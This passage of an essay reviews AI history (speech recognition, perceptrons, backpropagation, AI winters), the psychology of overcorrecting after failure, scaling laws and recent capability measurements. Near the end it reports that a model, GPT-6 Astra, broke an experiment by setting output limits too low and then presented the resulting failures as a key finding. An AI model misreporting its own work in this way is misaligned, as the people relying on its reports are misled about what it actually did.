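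The acoustic model was a hidden Markov model, which treats a word such as "six" as a sequence of states, each standing for part of a sound. At each moment the speaker either stays in the same state or moves to the next, and makes a noise that depends on the state. The states are called "hidden" because a computer can pick up only the noises. IBM sorted the noises into 200 kinds and recorded one every hundredth of a second. From many recordings, it estimated how likely each state was to produce each kind of noise and how readily speakers moved from one state to the next. The computer could then calculate how probable a new recording would be if the speaker had said "six", and if the speaker had said "sick".

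IBM's language model estimated the probability of each word from the two words before it. After "cup of", "tea" is much more likely than "tee", so the computer writes "tea" even though the two sound identical. Many reasonable three-word sequences never appeared in IBM's collected text, so the group blended these estimates with others based on word pairs and single words. This is a very crude version of the guessing that Pierce had described on the train, and it involves no understanding of the conversation.

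The linguist Stan Petrick had offered to supply the grammar instead, telling his colleagues, "Don't worry, I will just make a little grammar," but he never did. The resulting system, Tangora, had a vocabulary of 5,000 words. It needed separate training for each user's voice, and users had to pause between words. Jelinek's group had promised its managers that the system would run at close to the speed of speech by 1984, and Jelinek says it did.

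ARPA's researchers mostly relied on hand-written rules and on matching sounds to stored patterns. Their programme officially met its goals, but Jelinek points out that they had chosen an easy task. At each point in a sentence, the computer had to choose, on average, between the equivalent of two equally likely words, compared with about seven in IBM's first experiments. Jelinek thought the best of ARPA's systems was one that two students, James and Janet Baker, had built with hidden Markov models. The Bakers later founded a company that in 1997 sold dictation software that let people speak to a personal computer without pausing.

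IBM's group also addressed Pierce's complaint that nobody learned anything, by testing rival methods on the same recordings and counting the errors. DARPA adopted this approach for a new speech programme in 1986, partly, Liberman says, to reassure people who suspected more glamour and deceit. Many small improvements added up over the following decades. But Church, who helped lead the revival of statistical methods, thinks nobody has properly answered Pierce yet. Test scores don't prove that a system is useful, and matching patterns may teach engineers little about how speech works. Later results have shown that the systems are useful, but not necessarily that they teach engineers much about speech.

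Neural networks then sped up progress in speech recognition. In 2011, a conventional system got 27.4% of the words wrong on a standard set of recorded telephone conversations. Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft reduced this to 18.5% with a neural network of many layers. In 2016 another Microsoft team reported just under 6%, about the same as professional transcribers. Those recordings were fairly clean. In a 2018 lecture recommended by Language Log's *Canoe schemata nama gary anaconda*, the speech researcher Michael Picheny argued that machines still had a long way to go with noise, accents and unfamiliar subjects. By 2025 and 2026 software was captioning live video, taking minutes of meetings and holding spoken conversations, though it still made more mistakes when several people talked at once.

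Pierce was right about the machines of 1969, and general speech recognition remained "far away" for more than twenty-five years afterwards. He may also have been partly right about what the problem required, since the best current systems do draw on an extensive knowledge of language. In his letter's abstract he suggested only that people ask themselves why they were working in the field, and he never explicitly told them to give up. But Liberman takes the letter to imply that engineers should wait until scientists understood speech. That would have been bad advice, because IBM made its progress with a model of language that no linguist would have accepted as an explanation of how language works.

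People doubted for a long time whether the work was worth the money. In October 2011, Church wrote that decades of investment in speech recognition and translation should by then have brought a reasonable return, meaning something that almost everyone used almost every day. Apple released Siri, its voice assistant for the iPhone, that same month.

### Neural networks

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned to sort patterns into two classes. The US Navy paid for the work, and *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the perceptron to lead to a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

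A perceptron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. When the perceptron gets an example wrong, a simple rule adjusts the weights. Rosenblatt and others proved that if any set of weights can sort the examples correctly, the rule will eventually find one. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that for some simple tasks no such set exists.

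The standard example is exclusive-or, in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. The four cases require the following:

- With both inputs 0, the total is 0 and the output should be 0, so *t* is at least 0.
- With only the first input 1, the output should be 1, so *a* is greater than *t*.
- With only the second input 1, the output should be 1, so *b* is greater than *t*.
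- With both inputs 1, the output should be 0, so *a* + *b* is no greater than *t*.

If *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*, their sum is greater than 2*t*, and 2*t* is at least as large as *t* because *t* isn't negative. So *a* + *b* is greater than *t*, which contradicts the last requirement. More training can't help the perceptron, because no values of *a*, *b* and *t* meet all the requirements.

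Minsky and Papert proved much more than this, including that a perceptron can't tell whether a drawn figure is in one piece unless some of its units each take in a large part of the picture. Exclusive-or also turns up in practical work. Church describes comments collected by operators at the telephone company AT&T, in which an expression like "Mickey Mouse" was bad news for AT&T if it described the company and good news if it described a competitor. A program that only adds up a score for each word can't capture that difference.

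A second layer solves the problem. One unit outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and another outputs 1 only if both are. A final unit subtracts the second output from the first, which gives exclusive-or. Researchers knew this in 1969, but they had no good way to train such a network, because when the final output was wrong they couldn't tell which earlier weights had caused the error. Minsky and Papert reported an "intuitive judgment that the extension [to more layers] is sterile", but they didn't prove that such networks would fail, and they called confirming or rejecting their judgment an important research problem.

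Many readers took the conjecture as part of the proof. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the participants for a history published in 1996, thinks the usual story, in which one book killed a promising field, is too simple. Neural-network research was already in difficulty by the mid-1960s because nobody could train networks with several layers, and Rosenblatt himself had discussed the limits of his machines. People came to treat the book as a verdict on neural networks in general as symbolic AI became the main approach. When neural networks came back in the 1980s, their supporters retold the story with Minsky and Papert as the villains.

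American funding for the field fell to almost nothing, according to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser cites. Work continued elsewhere, including in Japan, where Kunihiko Fukushima published a many-layered network for recognising shapes in 1980.

The missing training method was backpropagation. Several people had found versions of it earlier, but David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. They replaced the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve *s*, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. Take a chain with one unit in each layer. The input *x* produces *h* = *s*(*ux*), and *h* produces the output *y* = *s*(*vh*), where *u* and *v* are weights. If the correct answer is *c* and the error is *E* = ½(*y* − *c*)², the chain rule of calculus gives the effect of each weight on the error:

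d*E*/d*v* = (*y* − *c*) · *s*′(*vh*) · *h*

d*E*/d*u* = (*y* − *c*) · *s*′(*vh*) · *v* · *s*′(*ux*) · *x*

The expressions for the earlier and later weights begin with the same two factors. The computer can therefore work backwards from the output, reusing what it has already calculated, and find every weight's effect on the error in about the time it takes to run the network a few times. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This would not work with Rosenblatt's threshold, because its slope *s*′ is zero almost everywhere.

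In a new prologue in 1988, which Church quotes, Minsky and Papert wrote that "little of significance had changed since 1969", though they allowed that some recent discoveries might prove fundamental. Their judgment looked fair for a while. Banks used neural networks to read cheques in the 1990s, but most machine learning researchers preferred other methods.

The result that changed their minds came from ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each picture and was marked wrong only if none of them was right. The winner in 2011 had an error rate of about 26%. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network with eight trained layers and 60 million weights. They had trained it with backpropagation on two graphics chips in under a week.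 Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the best of the other teams. By 2015 the winning network's error rate was under 4%.

Some experts who accepted this result still doubted that it would carry over to language. Nautilus' *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning* reports that Michael Jordan, a leading machine learning researcher, was much less convinced that huge amounts of data and "black-box learning architectures" were the way forward in language. According to the article, gains in language had indeed been more modest so far than those in speech and vision. Neural networks now underlie the leading systems for translation, speech recognition and conversation. A historian who describes most of AI's earlier history as disappointment writes in Communications of the ACM that in the 2010s neural networks "exceeded expectations in one application after another".

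Minsky and Papert proved that a single-layer perceptron can't compute exclusive-or, and that is still true. They were wrong to suspect that adding layers would lead nowhere, but they said it was a suspicion. Refuting it took more than the right algorithm, since backpropagation was well known for 26 years before the ImageNet result. The main changes by 2012 were in the amount of data and computing power, which later research on scaling studied.

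### How long the doubters were right

Google's neural translator came 50 years after the ALPAC report, Microsoft's result on telephone speech 47 years after Pierce's letter, and the ImageNet result 43 years after *Perceptrons*. Useful products appeared sooner, but a prediction in 1969 that none of these fields would have a general success within twenty-five years would have been correct. These cases therefore do not support a forecast of AGI before 2028. They are evidence against concluding from the failure of present methods that no method will work.

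These cases also show that a judgement about how far off a technology is will go out of date. ALPAC's tests were good evidence about the years just after 1966 but almost none about 2010, when people had different methods and far more data and computing power. This doesn't explain why many experts stayed doubtful anyway.

The funders were less clearly wrong. More money in 1967 would have gone largely to programs with hand-written rules, and probably wouldn't have produced good translations by 1980. IBM's method needed millions of machine-readable sentences and computers that could process them. But the cuts also discouraged people from trying other approaches, and the one ALPAC preferred, a scientific theory of language first and applications later, was not the one that worked. Pierce did anticipate that scale would matter. When he asked for money for computational linguistics, he warned that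 "miniature models of language have proved seriously deceptive", and that researchers could face the real problems only with a grammar, dictionary and collection of text above a certain size.

### Cases where doubt held up

Machine translation, speech recognition and neural networks are famous examples because the doubters were wrong, but over the same period doubters were right about several of the largest projects in AI.

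Japan's Fifth Generation project ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost around $400 million. Its planners wanted computers that could converse, translate and reason like experts, and they proposed to build them from many processors working in parallel on problems in formal logic. The project produced working parallel computers, but there was no market for them and they did not do what the planners had hoped. When it ended, the Japanese government offered the software free to anyone. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck had warned Americans in a 1983 book that Japan might take the lead in computing by this route, and people who thought the alarm exaggerated were right.

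Expert systems are a more mixed case. Muehlhauser repeats an estimate that DuPont's hundred programs were saving it $10 million a year, or about $100,000 each, so sceptics who called the technology worthless were wrong. But the programs did not replace doctors and lawyers, as had been promised. Specialists found it hard to put their knowledge into rules, large sets of rules were difficult to maintain, and the programs lacked the common sense to handle unusual cases. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began a project called Cyc to supply that common sense by writing it down, one fact at a time. The historian in Communications of the ACM thinks it mainly showed the limits of symbolic AI. Decades later IBM lost billions trying to build a healthcare business on Watson, the program that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

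The sceptics in these cases were right about the methods and the timetables, but any who said the goals were impossible were wrong. The Fifth Generation project failed, so someone who predicted that in 1982 was correct. Computers can now hold a conversation and translate, as the project's planners wanted, but this took some forty years and came from neural networks rather than formal logic.

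## Why people can become too cautious after a failure

People usually become more careful after a costly mistake, and sometimes they overcorrect, becoming more careful than the evidence warrants. If AI researchers, funders or readers overcorrected after the failed promises of the 1960s and 1980s, their later doubts about AI deserve less weight.

### How to recognise overcorrection

Caution after a failure may be fully justified. It is excessive if later estimates err mostly on the cautious side. Suppose an engineer who always finishes six months late starts adding six months to every estimate. The engineer has corrected the error if the next projects finish early about as often as late, but has overcorrected if nearly all finish early.

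The errors also have to be independent. When neural networks suddenly improved at recognising images in 2012, everyone who had expected slow progress was too pessimistic, but they had all made the same error.

This test can't yet show that experts were too pessimistic about AGI. AGI had not arrived by late 2026, so a researcher who said in 1975 that it was at least fifty years away was right. Any evidence that experts overcorrected has to come from narrower questions, such as what neural networks could do.

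### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain observed that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never do so again, but will never jump on a cold one either, as Fujikawa recounts in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, argued that people and organisations make the same mistake when they repeat what worked and avoid what didn't. They discover that they overestimated something when they try it again, but if they underestimate it, they stop trying it and never discover their error. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) gives the example of people who go back to restaurants they liked, and so rarely discover that a place where they had a bad meal is usually good.

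Suppose a field of research is worth 10 a year on average, but the first year is equally likely to return 4 or 16. A funder could get 8 a year by spending the money elsewhere. If the first return is 4, the funder drops the field and goes on valuing it at 4, because no new results arrive to change the estimate. If the first return is 16, the funder continues, later returns average 10, and the estimate falls towards 10. If many funders do this, half end up valuing the field at 4 and the other half at about 10. Their average estimate is about 7, even though the first results were as likely to be too good as too bad and nobody misread them.

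Funders often reduce a budget instead of ending it, but *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that this doesn't remove the bias. Suppose two funders each see one year of results from a field whose true average is 10. The one who sees a 4 pays for one more year, and the one who sees a 16 pays for nine more. On average, their estimates move to 7 and 10.6, and the mean of those is 8.8, which is still too low. In the paper's own example, learners try an option twice, then ten more times if the results were good but only once more if they were bad. About 59% of them end up underestimating it. The bias disappears in the long run if they keep trying, but in a field with a small budget that may take a very long time.

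Careful reasoning helps only partly. Learners who follow Bayes' rule give less weight to a short trial, and Denrell proves that they are not too pessimistic on average. Most of them still end up with a low opinion of what they tried. In simulations where half of the options were worse than average, between 53% and 58% of these learners believed that their option was one of the worse ones. The optimists balance out the average because they have more evidence and hold more extreme views. Someone who gave up on a field after a short trial may therefore be right to have a low opinion of it, but should not be very sure.

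According to Denrell and March, the bias works against options that are risky or new. A risky option is more likely to start with a very bad result, and a new method often does badly until people have learned how to use it. Neural networks in the 1960s were both risky and new.

### What a funding cut does to the evidence

When a government cuts a line of research, it stops funding the work that could show the cut was a mistake. This happened to some extent after the American cuts to machine translation and neural networks.

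Even the knowledge that neural networks existed faded. *Between the Booms*, a historian's column in Communications of the ACM about AI after the expert-systems boom, says that AI textbooks no longer discussed them by the 1980s. It says computer scientists saw them as "an old, discredited thing" in the late 1970s and "a new, exciting thing" in the mid-1990s. In 1994 the professor in charge of AI research at Manchester University listed them as the most recent of the field's few successes, although they were as old as the field.

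In 2009 Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped to popularise backpropagation, began a summer project at Microsoft to apply neural networks to speech. Within months, he and two graduate students had matched a system that one of the world's largest companies had spent more than a decade building. The speech industry had probably been undervaluing neural networks for some time, though how long is unclear because the same experiment in 1990 would have had far less data and computing power and might well have failed.

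### People who lived through poor stock returns

The best evidence that a bad experience can make people cautious for decades comes from investors. In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel (2009) used American surveys of household finances from 1964 to 2004. For each household, they calculated the average inflation-adjusted stock market return since the head of the household was born. They then compared people of different ages in the same year, who could all read the same market history but had lived through different parts of it, and adjusted for age, income and other differences between households.

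They also let the data determine how much each year counted. For a return *k* years ago, the weight is proportional to

(age − *k*)^λ

If λ is 0, every year since birth counts equally, and if it is above 0, recent years count for more. They estimated λ at 1.3 for the decision to own shares. At that value, a fifty-year-old gives a return from 25 years ago about 40% as much weight as last year's.

On average, 28.5% of households owned shares. A household with an experienced return of 11% a year, near the top of the range, was about 10.6 percentage points more likely to own shares than one with a return of 5.9%, near the bottom. After adjusting for how much the households had saved, the gap was about 8 points. Among shareholders, those with the higher experienced return also put 5.7 percentage points more of their savings into shares.

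In a later summary, Malmendier and Nagel used their estimates to predict the effect of the 2008 crash, when American shares lost about 36% after inflation. They expected share ownership to fall by about 6 percentage points among 30-year-olds, about 20% of whom owned shares, and by 3 points among 60-year-olds. They predicted that most of the effect would be gone after thirty years.

Bad experiences might make people expect lower returns from stocks, or just make them dislike risk more. Only the lower expectations could count as a mistaken forecast. The study wasn't designed to separate the two explanations, but poor stock returns put people off stocks and not bonds, which suggests that their expectations had changed. The published version of *Depression Babies* (2011) also reports that people who had experienced poor returns were more pessimistic about future stock returns.

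Both bad and good experiences can mislead people. Young households owned relatively few shares in the early 1980s, after the poor returns of the 1970s, and so missed much of the long rise that followed. By the late 1990s, years of high returns had led young investors to own a lot of shares before the market crashed.

It isn't clear how far this applies to AI. The people in the surveys were ordinary savers who saw a new market return every year, whereas AI researchers are specialists who have lived through two winters at most. The effect isn't universal even among savers. *About depression babies and red diaper babies* (Cordes and Dierkes, 2017) found that experience of economic growth had a similar effect on people raised in West Germany, but not on those raised in communist East Germany. The research makes it plausible that researchers who went through an AI winter stayed cautious for decades.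 It also suggests that such caution fades as younger people replace them, and many of today's AI researchers started work after the second winter.

### How AI researchers became careful

According to the histories Muehlhauser read, by the mid-1970s most AI researchers had begun to see how hard human-level AI would be and to avoid optimistic predictions. He found few experts discussing it as a medium-term prospect after about 1973, partly because researchers had learned from the failure of the earlier forecasts.

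Much of this caution was a response to results. The computer scientist Danny Hillis remembered MIT's AI laboratory as being in "explosive growth" when he visited in 1974. By the time he joined a few years later, researchers had found that methods that worked in simple demonstrations did not work on larger problems. Nils Nilsson wrote that the field turned from general problem-solving to expert programs in the 1970s, partly because building general systems was "very hard". He was right about the difficulty, so the turn to expert programs was not an overcorrection.

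After the second AI winter, people avoided the term "artificial intelligence" as well as the forecasts. Companies kept selling programs that followed hand-written rules, but in the 1990s they called them "business logic", according to Communications of the ACM. Researchers promoted neural networks as machine learning, deep learning or big data, because the winter had damaged the term's reputation and supporters of symbolic AI ran the field's main associations. In 2011 the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine learning specialists to help choose its papers, but few were interested. Rodney Brooks, now a prominent critic of AI hype, complained in 1991 that nobody talked about reproducing all of human intelligence any more and that the field was in "a retreat into specialized subproblems".

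Relabelling made AI's record look worse than it was. IBM did not think of its speech recognition group as doing AI, although ARPA had classed its own speech programme as AI. Someone in 2005 who judged AI only by products labelled AI would have missed much of the progress in speech recognition and neural networks. They could have kept their low opinion of AI for years while the technology improved, as in the hot stove effect.

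### Counting the same failure twice

Muehlhauser asks whether people should correct for the errors in earlier predictions. The answer depends partly on whether the forecasters have already made that correction. Suppose a researcher looks at current technology and thinks AGI is ten years away, but remembers how optimistic earlier researchers were and says twenty. A reader who remembers the same history then doubles the estimate again, to forty. If one doubling was the right correction, the reader's estimate is twenty years too late.

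To avoid this, the reader has to find out how the forecaster arrived at the number. This is easy with Davidson's calculation, which openly counts the years of failure, but harder with an executive who names a date in an interview. An early date doesn't prove that the executive ignored the history, because the date might have been even earlier if they had. Whether recent forecasts have been too early or too late would be a better guide than what Simon got wrong in 1960.

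A good reply to this argument is that if the failures of the 1960s taught most experts to keep quiet about dates, the people who still published dates were probably the ones who had learned least from them. Readers should then still discount published forecasts, even though the field as a whole has become more careful. This applies less to surveys, because they include people who would otherwise say nothing. Readers can also discount a forecast for a separate reason, such as the forecaster's financial interests, without counting anything twice.

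### When dropping a field is the right choice

Denrell does not recommend giving every option the same number of trials, since it makes little sense to keep testing something that has done much worse than the alternatives. Denrell and March add that people who guard against dropping good options too early become more likely to persist with bad ones.

Suppose ten fields have each returned 4 a year so far. One of them will return 10 from now on and the others will stay at 4, but nobody knows which one. The money spent on each field would return 6 a year elsewhere. Funding all ten for another year returns 46 instead of 60, a loss of 14. If one year is enough to identify the good field, the funder then gains 4 a year from it and makes up the loss in less than four years. If identifying it takes twenty years, the loss is 280, and making that up takes another seventy. A funder who dropped all ten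 fields would be wrong about one of them but might still have made the best decision.

Keeping a few small groups going can be much cheaper. If they could identify the good field in the same twenty years for a tenth of the money, the loss would be only 28, which the funder would make up in seven years. Neural network research survived in roughly this way, through groups led by Hinton in Toronto, Yann LeCun in New York, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Lugano. But small fields with loyal researchers can still fail. Artificial life, which tried to reproduce the processes of living things in computers, had devoted supporters in the 1990s but faded as a discipline.

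The loss of confidence in symbolic AI also had benefits. Communications of the ACM says it made room for new ideas, including Judea Pearl's methods for reasoning with probabilities, which soon became central to the field. Caution may also have protected AI from another bust. The warnings of 1984 did not prevent the second winter, but no third one followed in the 1990s or 2000s, when researchers promised less. However, investors had also put much less money into AI by then, so they had less to lose.

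### A sceptic's account of his own mistake

In 2015 Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, went to a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. He was surprised to find most of them talking about the dangers of AI. In an article, he worried that speculation about a technology that did not exist would distract the movement from the world's poorest people and from animals. Eleven years later, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, he wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong" and examined the rules of thumb that had misled him.

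One reason he doubted AI's importance was that if it were so important, mainstream scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. He now thinks these institutions are worse at predicting the future than he had assumed, or less interested in trying. He also distrusted anything that resembled "futurism". He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but not a machine that could outsmart people.

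Matthews doesn't say that AI's broken promises caused his distrust of futurism, so he is not a clear case of overcorrection. But that distrust could have the same effect as the cat's fear of stoves, because someone who dismisses every speculative argument doesn't find out which ones were good.

He was wrong about how important AI would become, but that doesn't show how dangerous it is. He notes that the people he met in 2015 disagreed about the danger. He now works for the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, so he no longer judges this community as an outsider. His new rule is to trust the people who foresaw powerful AI "much, much more". He admits that this rule is blunt, and it could lead him to overcorrect.

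So far his views have changed less than that suggests. He still doubts that AI will make the economy grow by 30% a year, and he doesn't expect AI-run robot factories in the desert anytime soon. In 2015 he would have dismissed such predictions outright. Now he is extremely sceptical but willing to hear the case for them, which at least gives him a chance of finding out if he is wrong again.

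## Whether the reasons for caution in the 1970s and 1980s survived the results of scaling

Beyond the broken promises, the best-informed doubters of the 1970s and 1980s had technical reasons why AI could do so little. The obstacles they described count against present claims about AGI if they remain, but sceptics need newer reasons if engineers have overcome them.

### What the doubters thought was wrong

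In his 1973 report on British AI research, James Lighthill blamed many of the field's disappointments on the "combinatorial explosion". Many AI programs worked by searching through possibilities, whose number grows enormously as a problem gets bigger. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking ten moves ahead (five by each side) means considering 35¹⁰ sequences, nearly 3 million billion. A computer that checked a million a second would need 87 years. One a thousand times faster could look only about two moves further in the same time. Lighthill thought programs avoided this problem only where people had built in a lot of knowledge about the particular task, so success on one task did not carry over to others.

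In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Hubert Dreyfus complained that researchers would get a program to do a simple version of a task and count this as progress towards the full task, like a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon. This became known as the "first-step fallacy". The 1982 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes says that researchers who tried to take the next step usually ran into the combinatorial explosion. The historian who writes in *Communications of the ACM* met the problem as a student in the early 1990s. The methods he learned for searching databases were small versions of ones that worked in business, but the AI methods would have failed on a problem of realistic size.

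Dreyfus also thought that programs lacked common sense. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had illustrated the problem in 1960 with the sentence "The box was in the pen". A reader knows that "pen" means a child's playpen, because a box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. A programmer could add that fact, but there are countless others like it, and the program would also need rules for deciding which facts matter in a given situation. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that people manage without such rules, partly because they have bodies and grow up among other people.

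Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's 1965 report to be poor, but concluded that its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. He points out that Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed in the symbolic style of the day. Several of these claims have turned out to be false if taken literally. They were mostly right about the symbolic programs Dreyfus apparently had in mind, but we can learn little from them about neural networks.

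Expert systems had the same weakness in the 1980s. In 1984 John McCarthy wrote that MYCIN, a program that recommended treatments for infections, would prescribe two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else for a patient with cholera. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would already have died from loss of fluids. Specialists could add a rule about fluids, but writing rules took a great deal of work, and there were always more gaps to fill.

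Other people thought computers were too weak. Claude Shannon wrote in 1963 that simulated nerve networks had at best a few thousand cells, compared with ten billion in the brain (it has about 86 billion). He expected nothing spectacular from them for a decade or two. In 1976 Hans Moravec argued that computers were still around a million times too weak for intelligence. He compared computing power to the engine power of an aircraft, which can't take off without enough of it, however well it is designed.

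### The scaling laws

Scaling means improving a neural network by making it larger and training it with more data and computing power. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much this helps. They trained language models with 768 to 1.5 billion weights, not counting the weights that store the vocabulary. Each model reads text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its error on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and its overall error *L* is the average over many tokens.

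When neither data nor training time was in short supply, the error depended on the number of weights, *N*, in a very regular way:

*L*(*N*) = (*N*₀ / *N*)^0.076

*N*₀ is a constant. Making a model ten times as large multiplies its error by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, a cut of about 16%. Suppose a model typically gives the right token a probability of 1 in 20. Its error is ln 20, about 3.0. A 16% cut brings that down to about 2.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 12. That is a useful gain, but halving the error takes a model roughly 9,000 times as large. Surprisingly, the error kept falling at the same rate across the whole range, although Kaplan and colleagues said the gains would have to level off eventually.

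In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the recipe. Kaplan's results had suggested spending most of any extra computing power on larger models. Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models and concluded that developers should increase the size of the model and the amount of text in equal proportion. With *D* for the number of training tokens, they estimated:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

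The 1.69 is the error that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. The other two terms are the errors due to the model's limited size and limited training data. The table applies the formula to two DeepMind models that took similar amounts of computing power to train (the figures are rounded).

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Error from limited size | Error from limited data | Total error |
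|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Gopher was too big for the amount of text it was trained on. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size but did better on nearly all the tests that DeepMind gave both models. Other researchers later got somewhat different constants from the same data, but they also found that model size and the amount of training text should grow together.

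Since both papers appeared, developers have added other methods, above all reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The formulas in the papers also estimate only a model's prediction error, and nobody could use them to work out which tasks a model can do. In 2020 OpenAI gave arithmetic problems to GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, and to a version with 13 billion. Kaplan's formula puts the larger model's error only about 18% lower, but the larger model got every two-digit addition right, while the smaller one managed about half of its two-digit additions and subtractions. On five-digit additions GPT-3 was right only about 9% of the time.

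Part of the explanation is that small improvements on each step compound over a long task. If a task takes fifty steps and one mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 0.5% of attempts. At 99% a step, it will finish about 60%. Steady progress on each step can therefore look like a sudden new ability, and a sceptic who saw a model fail nearly every time one year had little idea how close it was to succeeding.

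### Which of the old obstacles remain

The shortage of computing power has mostly gone. Moravec was right that it mattered, since researchers had known about backpropagation for decades before they had the machines to make it work on a large scale. The labour of writing knowledge by hand has gone too, because language models learn from text. Nobody had to write the millions of rules that an expert system would have needed to discuss cholera, chess and tax law.

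The combinatorial explosion is a mathematical fact, but engineers have found a general way around it. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. A Go player has around 250 legal moves each turn, so there are about 10²⁴ possible sequences of ten moves. If a neural network narrows each turn to five promising moves, fewer than ten million sequences remain. Lighthill knew good hints would make a search manageable, but he assumed people would have to supply them separately for each problem. AlphaGo learned its hints from records of human games and from playing itself.

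Mathematical proof is a harder test, and early AI programs that searched for proofs soon ran into the combinatorial explosion. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best score on its hardest tier, Tier 4, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the newsletter Latent Space reported that the model had scored 97.6%.

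On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, and wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The people who maintain Lean certified the proof the next day. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, suggests it might be the most important advance in mathematics in a century. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, but he says Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof ran to 17 million lines. Even if each line had offered only two choices, the number of possibilities in a blind search would have had more than five million digits.

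This removes Lighthill's objection for mathematics, but mathematics suits the new methods unusually well because a computer can check a proof, so a model can make huge numbers of attempts and learn from the ones that work. Nobody can check a business plan or a choice of research topic in that way.

Computers' common sense has improved more than most doubters expected. In 2012 Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed testing it with pairs of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and the same sentence ending in "too small". You have to know how objects fit inside each other to tell what "it" refers to. The best program in a 2016 contest got 58% right, not far above guessing. By about 2020 language models scored around 90% without hand-written rules about how objects fit together.

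Doubters could reply that the models had memorised the patterns. In about 2024, the Communications of the ACM historian tested ChatGPT on a famous puzzle in which a game-show contestant decides whether to switch doors. It solved the standard version. When he changed a word or two so that switching no longer helped, it still advised switching in all six of his versions, including one where the contestant would be switching to an open door with a goat behind it. This was good evidence that the ChatGPT of the time relied on memorised patterns, but memorisation can't explain a proof that nobody had found before.

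Newer models still make mistakes that a sensible person would catch. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes asking GPT-6 Astra to run a small experiment on other AI models. Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This is much the same kind of mistake as MYCIN's treatment for cholera, though in a far more demanding job. Dreyfus's objection about common sense is weaker than it was, but it still applies.

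### Whether success on tests still misleads

The first-step fallacy is an error of reasoning, so better machines can't make it valid. But how often the first step leads to the next one may have changed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has measured this for software by giving AI models tasks of many lengths.

METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to each model's results, in which the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

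1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

The number *b* sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half, so *h* is called the model's 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work by itself. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

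The length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, or grew about 3.6 times a year, as METR (2026) reported in January. If the first-step fallacy described present AI well, models would have mastered short tasks and then stalled. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, and says GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

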